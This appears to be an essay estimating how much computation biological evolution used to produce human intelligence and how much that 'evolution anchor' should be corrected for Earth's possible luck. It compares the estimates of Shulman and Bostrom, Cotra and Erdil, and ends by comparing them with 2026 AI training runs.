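A trait can also be rare because it seldom helps the animals that have it. Arold argues that other species could have overcome the obstacles of brain size, energy and language, and that human intelligence is normally a disadvantage. He suggests that the emotional and social complexity it requires may be harmful. Dornhaus proposes that human brains grew through sexual selection, as peacocks' tails did, because they impressed potential mates. This would explain why they grew quickly and why other animals of the African savannah didn't evolve anything similar.

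Neither idea has much direct evidence. Sexual selection can explain almost any extravagant trait, and early humans' small populations don't show that their intelligence was useless to them. But in both ideas, how hard a brain is to build is separate from how often selection favors it. If human-level intelligence is rare mainly because selection seldom favors it, Earth could have been very lucky to produce it even though the design itself was easy to reach from an ape's brain.

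## How far the evidence limits upward corrections to compute estimates

An estimate of the computation behind human intelligence may need to be raised to account for evolution's luck. The size of the increase depends on which part of the history needed luck and how much computation it would take to try that part again. If natural selection seldom favours human-level intelligence, humans were lucky to evolve, but an engineer who selected for intelligence directly wouldn't need the same luck. Calculating the increase requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used.

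### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, which dominate animal life on land. They assume 10^19 living insects and give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Before farming, fewer than 10 million people were alive at once, each with under 10^11 neurons, so humans had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

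The simplest computer models of a neuron use about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. A model that realistically reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour uses 1.2 million, and the most detailed models use up to 10,000 times that. Models that treat neurons in groups might need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simplest single-neuron models. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, a human brain would perform about 10^14 operations per second. That is within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 in a report on brain computation from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

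Shulman and Bostrom calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of all these neurons in one year. Their answer was 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, though their own inputs put the low end at about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16, and they thought even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. For the simplest neuron models, the total amount of computation is:

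10^25 neurons × 1,000 operations per second × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 3 × 10^44 operations

Cotra's 2020 evolution anchor is about 3,000 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, and that each performed about 10,000 operations per second. This gives a total of 10^41 operations over 10^16 seconds. Since a nematode has about 300 neurons, her figures imply roughly 30 times fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. They also imply about 30 times less computation per neuron, over a third of the time.

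These figures can be checked against the energy available to life. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil calculated the most computation that the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support in theory, then reduced it because living things are much less efficient than that and use only a small part of the energy. He got 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body instead of the theoretical limit and got about 2 × 10^40. If they are right, the figure of 3 × 10^44 is more than 10,000 times too high, and the assumption that every insect has a fruit fly's brain can explain only part of the difference.

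A simulation would also need an environment for the animals to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running a world as detailed as the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, and one as detailed as an atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. Simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom would take about 10^60, even at an unrealistically low one operation per atom per second. It's hard to see why evolving intelligence would require that much detail, but if it does, the environment is a bigger concern than luck.

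### Repaying luck by running evolution again

None of these totals allows for the possibility that Earth was lucky. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil corrects for this by dividing the total by the chance of success, which assumes that engineers would rerun evolution until it succeeded. If every run has the same independent chance *P* of success, the average number of runs is 1/*P*. Being 95% sure of at least one success takes about three times as many runs.

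Engineers would probably do better than this, because they could study why a run failed and change something before the next one. But the assumption is reasonable for an upper limit, which should hold even if engineers learned nothing from their failures.

One respondent suggested to Erdil that evolution might just as well have been unlucky, in which case the correction could go either way, perhaps by a factor of ten. This overlooks the selection effect, which makes observers likely to find more good luck in their planet's past than an average planet has had. Erdil answered that we see no alien civilisations, which suggests that evolution on Earth was very lucky at some point, unless whatever makes civilisations rare happens after the stage we have reached. He added that all the luck might have been in an early step such as the origin of life. If there was no special luck after that, compute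 estimates would need no upward correction for it.

### Three stages

It therefore helps to divide the history into three periods: up to early nervous systems, from early nervous systems to complex cognition, and from complex cognition to humans.

The evolution anchor counts only computation by neurons, so it leaves out everything before the first nervous systems. Even if the origin of life had a one in 10^1000 chance, the anchor would need no correction for it, because AI developers don't have to evolve cells. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy.

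There are two reasons to be careful about leaving this stage out. First, Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that some developments useful for AI came before nervous systems, such as ways of organising genomes that may make evolution a better search method. Second, they point out that models of single neurons predict real neurons impressively well but might still miss something subtle that matters. If artificial neurons lacked an important and improbable feature of real ones, engineers would have to find it, and the estimate would have to include the luck involved in evolving it. The success of artificial neural networks makes it less likely that they lack such a feature.

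Convergent evolution limits how far compute estimates can be corrected upward for the middle stage, from early nervous systems to complex cognition. If the lineages are independent, multiplying an estimate by a million because of this stage requires treating the octopus's complex cognition as a one-in-a-million coincidence.

The evidence from other animals also keeps the average correction small. Without it, even a slight chance of an enormous correction makes the average enormous. But the evidence counts against each possible correction in proportion to its size. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.4 that the middle stage needs no correction should end up with an average correction of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, however large the other corrections they consider.

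That result is fragile because it assumes certainty that the other animals have complex cognition. Suppose the remaining 0.6 of the probability was on a correction of a million, and there was a 1% chance of mistakenly finding complex cognition in another lineage when none had evolved it. The probability of the large correction would fall to about 1.5%, but the average correction would still be about 15,000. This average depends almost entirely on the least likely cases, so it is more informative to say that the middle stage probably needs little correction.

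The evidence hardly limits the correction for the last stage, from complex cognition to humans. No other lineage has completed it, but this barely helps distinguish a moderately difficult step from an extremely improbable one. The timing model favours an easy last stage, but only by a factor of 3 to 10. Someone who began by thinking an easy last stage and a one-in-a-million one equally likely would still give the latter a probability of 9% to 25%.

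### What a second try would cost

A small chance of success in the last stage doesn't necessarily make the whole estimate much larger. This depends on whether engineers can save their progress. Let *C* be the computation that one run of a stage uses and *P* the chance that the run succeeds. If engineers can store the simulated animals at the end of each stage and restart from there, the average cost is the sum of *C*/*P* over the stages:

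cost with saved progress = *C*₂/*P*₂ + *C*₃/*P*₃

Here 2 stands for the middle stage and 3 for the last. If every try has to start again from the first neurons, the average cost is the total computation divided by the product of the chances:

cost when starting afresh = (*C*₂ + *C*₃) / (*P*₂ × *P*₃)

Suppose that the middle stage uses 3 × 10^44 operations, nearly all of the total for the whole history, and succeeds half the time, while the last stage has only a one-in-a-million chance of success. The last stage lasted about six million years, and simulating only the neurons of human ancestors over that period would take about 2 × 10^35 operations.

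With saved progress, the middle stage takes 6 × 10^44 operations on average and the million attempts at the last stage take 2 × 10^41, so the total is still about 6 × 10^44. Starting from the beginning each time takes 6 × 10^50 operations. Abandoning a run as soon as the middle stage failed would save almost nothing, because the run would already have used nearly all its computation.

The same one-in-a-million luck therefore makes almost no difference to the compute required if progress is saved, but multiplies it by a million otherwise. With saved progress, the last stage would need more compute than the middle stage only if its chance of success were below about one in three billion.

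Counting only human ancestors may underestimate the computation needed, because they evolved among predators, prey and competitors. If engineers had to simulate every animal on Earth for the last six million years, one run of the last stage would take about 2 × 10^42 operations, and a million runs would take 2 × 10^48. The last stage would then take more computation than the middle one if its chance of success were below about one in 300. But Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could probably test an animal's abilities with far less computation than its brain would use in a lifetime, and simple stand-ins might be able to replace most of the other species.

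Picking out human ancestors also uses hindsight, since nobody watching 10 million years ago would have known which lineage to follow. This matters much less, because trying all eight clever lineages on Mussini's list would take roughly eight times as much compute, if their populations had similar numbers of neurons.

### If the luck was in the starting point

Saving a clever animal and starting new runs from it helps engineers only if its brain design can be extended to human level. If it can't, every run that starts from that animal will fail, and engineers will have to evolve another clever animal.

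Suppose one clever design in a thousand can be extended, and a run starting from an extendable one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching human level. The overall chance for the last stage is still one in a million, but engineers would now have to complete the middle stage about a thousand times, which would take 6 × 10^47 operations. If only one design in a million could be extended, and every such design reached human level, the search would take 6 × 10^50 operations, the same as starting afresh every time.

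The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on whether other animals' brains are dead ends. The crow's brain is the best evidence against a very large correction of this kind, but it is not evidence against a correction for a lucky design that crows and humans both inherited from a common ancestor.

A rare trait in the common ancestor of octopuses and humans would have a similar effect. Suppose the trait had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving in the first 50 million years after neurons appeared. At 10^25 neurons, one run of that period would use about 1.6 × 10^43 operations, and a million runs would use 1.6 × 10^49. The true total would probably be much lower, because the earliest animals with nervous systems must have had far fewer neurons than today's animals. With a thousandth as many neurons, a million runs would use 1.6 × 10^46 operations. These figures assume that engineers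 could recognise the trait when it appeared. If its benefits became visible only hundreds of millions of years later, they would have to run most of the middle stage to detect it, and the total would return to about 6 × 10^50.

The table compares these cases, each of which includes one lucky event with a one-in-a-million chance. The last column gives the compute required as a multiple of the uncorrected estimate of 3 × 10^44.

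| Where the luck was | How engineers retry | Operations | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage | Saved progress, human ancestors only | 6 × 10^44 | 2 |
| Last stage | Saved progress, all animals | 2 × 10^48 | 6,000 |
| Half in the design, half in the last stage | A thousand clever designs, many runs from each | 6 × 10^47 | 2,000 |
| Entirely in the design | A million clever designs | 6 × 10^50 | 2 million |
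| Ancestral trait, recognised at once | Saved progress, 50 million years per run | 1.6 × 10^49 | 50,000 |
| Ancestral trait, recognised only later | Start afresh | 6 × 10^50 | 2 million |

The one-in-a-million chance is only an example. A smaller chance would raise every figure in the table, and convergence sets no lower limit on the chance in any of these cases.

### Erdil's limit of a million

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil later put the correction at no more than a factor of a million, which would raise Cotra's anchor to at most 10^47. He combined a model by Robin Hanson, in which one planet in about 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that expands through space, with the point that one long search achieves more than many short ones.

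In the timing model, the correction could be much smaller than 10^20 because a long run keeps each hard step once it has happened. With *n* hard steps, running one planet *k* times as long multiplies the chance of success by *k*^*n*, as long as that chance remains small. A run about 2,000 times as long would therefore make up for odds of one in 10^20 if there were six hard steps. With three steps, it would have to be about 5 million times as long.

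The saving disappears if there was only one hard step. If the last step had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, making up for it would take a million times as long, or a million separate runs of that stage. Hanson's figure of 10^20 also covers all luck, including any in the origin of life, which the evolution anchor leaves out. A factor of a million is therefore a reasonable guess if one accepts Hanson's model and spreads the luck over several steps, but it isn't a firm upper limit.

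Erdil also argued that compute estimates might need no correction. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, whereas the abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have evolved in the last 10 million years. He thought a hard step between apes and humans would imply about 100 hard steps in all, which is far too many. But the gaps vary at random in the timing model, so one short gap is only modest evidence against a hard last step.

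### What engineers could do better than evolution

Any correction for luck has to be weighed against evolution's wastefulness. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. In dangerous environments, animals often died before the benefits of learning could outweigh its drawbacks. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a very noisy test of an animal's abilities. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that they know of no good way to tell which.

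Even a saving of ten orders of magnitude would outweigh Erdil's factor of a million. The two adjustments also overlap. If evolution needed luck to find an environment that rewarded larger brains, engineers can supply that reward themselves, so their runs would be more likely to succeed than evolution was on Earth. But they would still need luck if the hard part was the design of the brain, because better rewards don't help much when there is no path of small improvements to follow.

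Cotra gave a probability of about 90% that the computation in the evolution anchor would be enough to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, though she considered a figure as low as 75% defensible. She based this mostly on how well machine learning already worked and didn't rely on evolution having been typical. Even a large correction for luck should therefore lower that probability much less than it raises the anchor.

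### Comparison with AI systems in 2026

Developers now train leading AI systems with a tiny fraction of the computation in any of these estimates. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26, though a reply there suggests that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more. By Cotra's count, evolution performed 5 × 10^26 operations in about 50 seconds. The anchor is some 200 trillion times larger than that, and training runs would take roughly 20 years to reach it if their computation kept growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it does now. Yet systems trained with so little computation already write software and hold conversations, which no animal except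 humans can do, so the anchor is now of little use for forecasting AI. These systems learned largely from text that people wrote, however, so how little computation they needed doesn't show that human-level intelligence was easy to evolve, and the anchor remains useful mainly for measuring how lucky evolution was.
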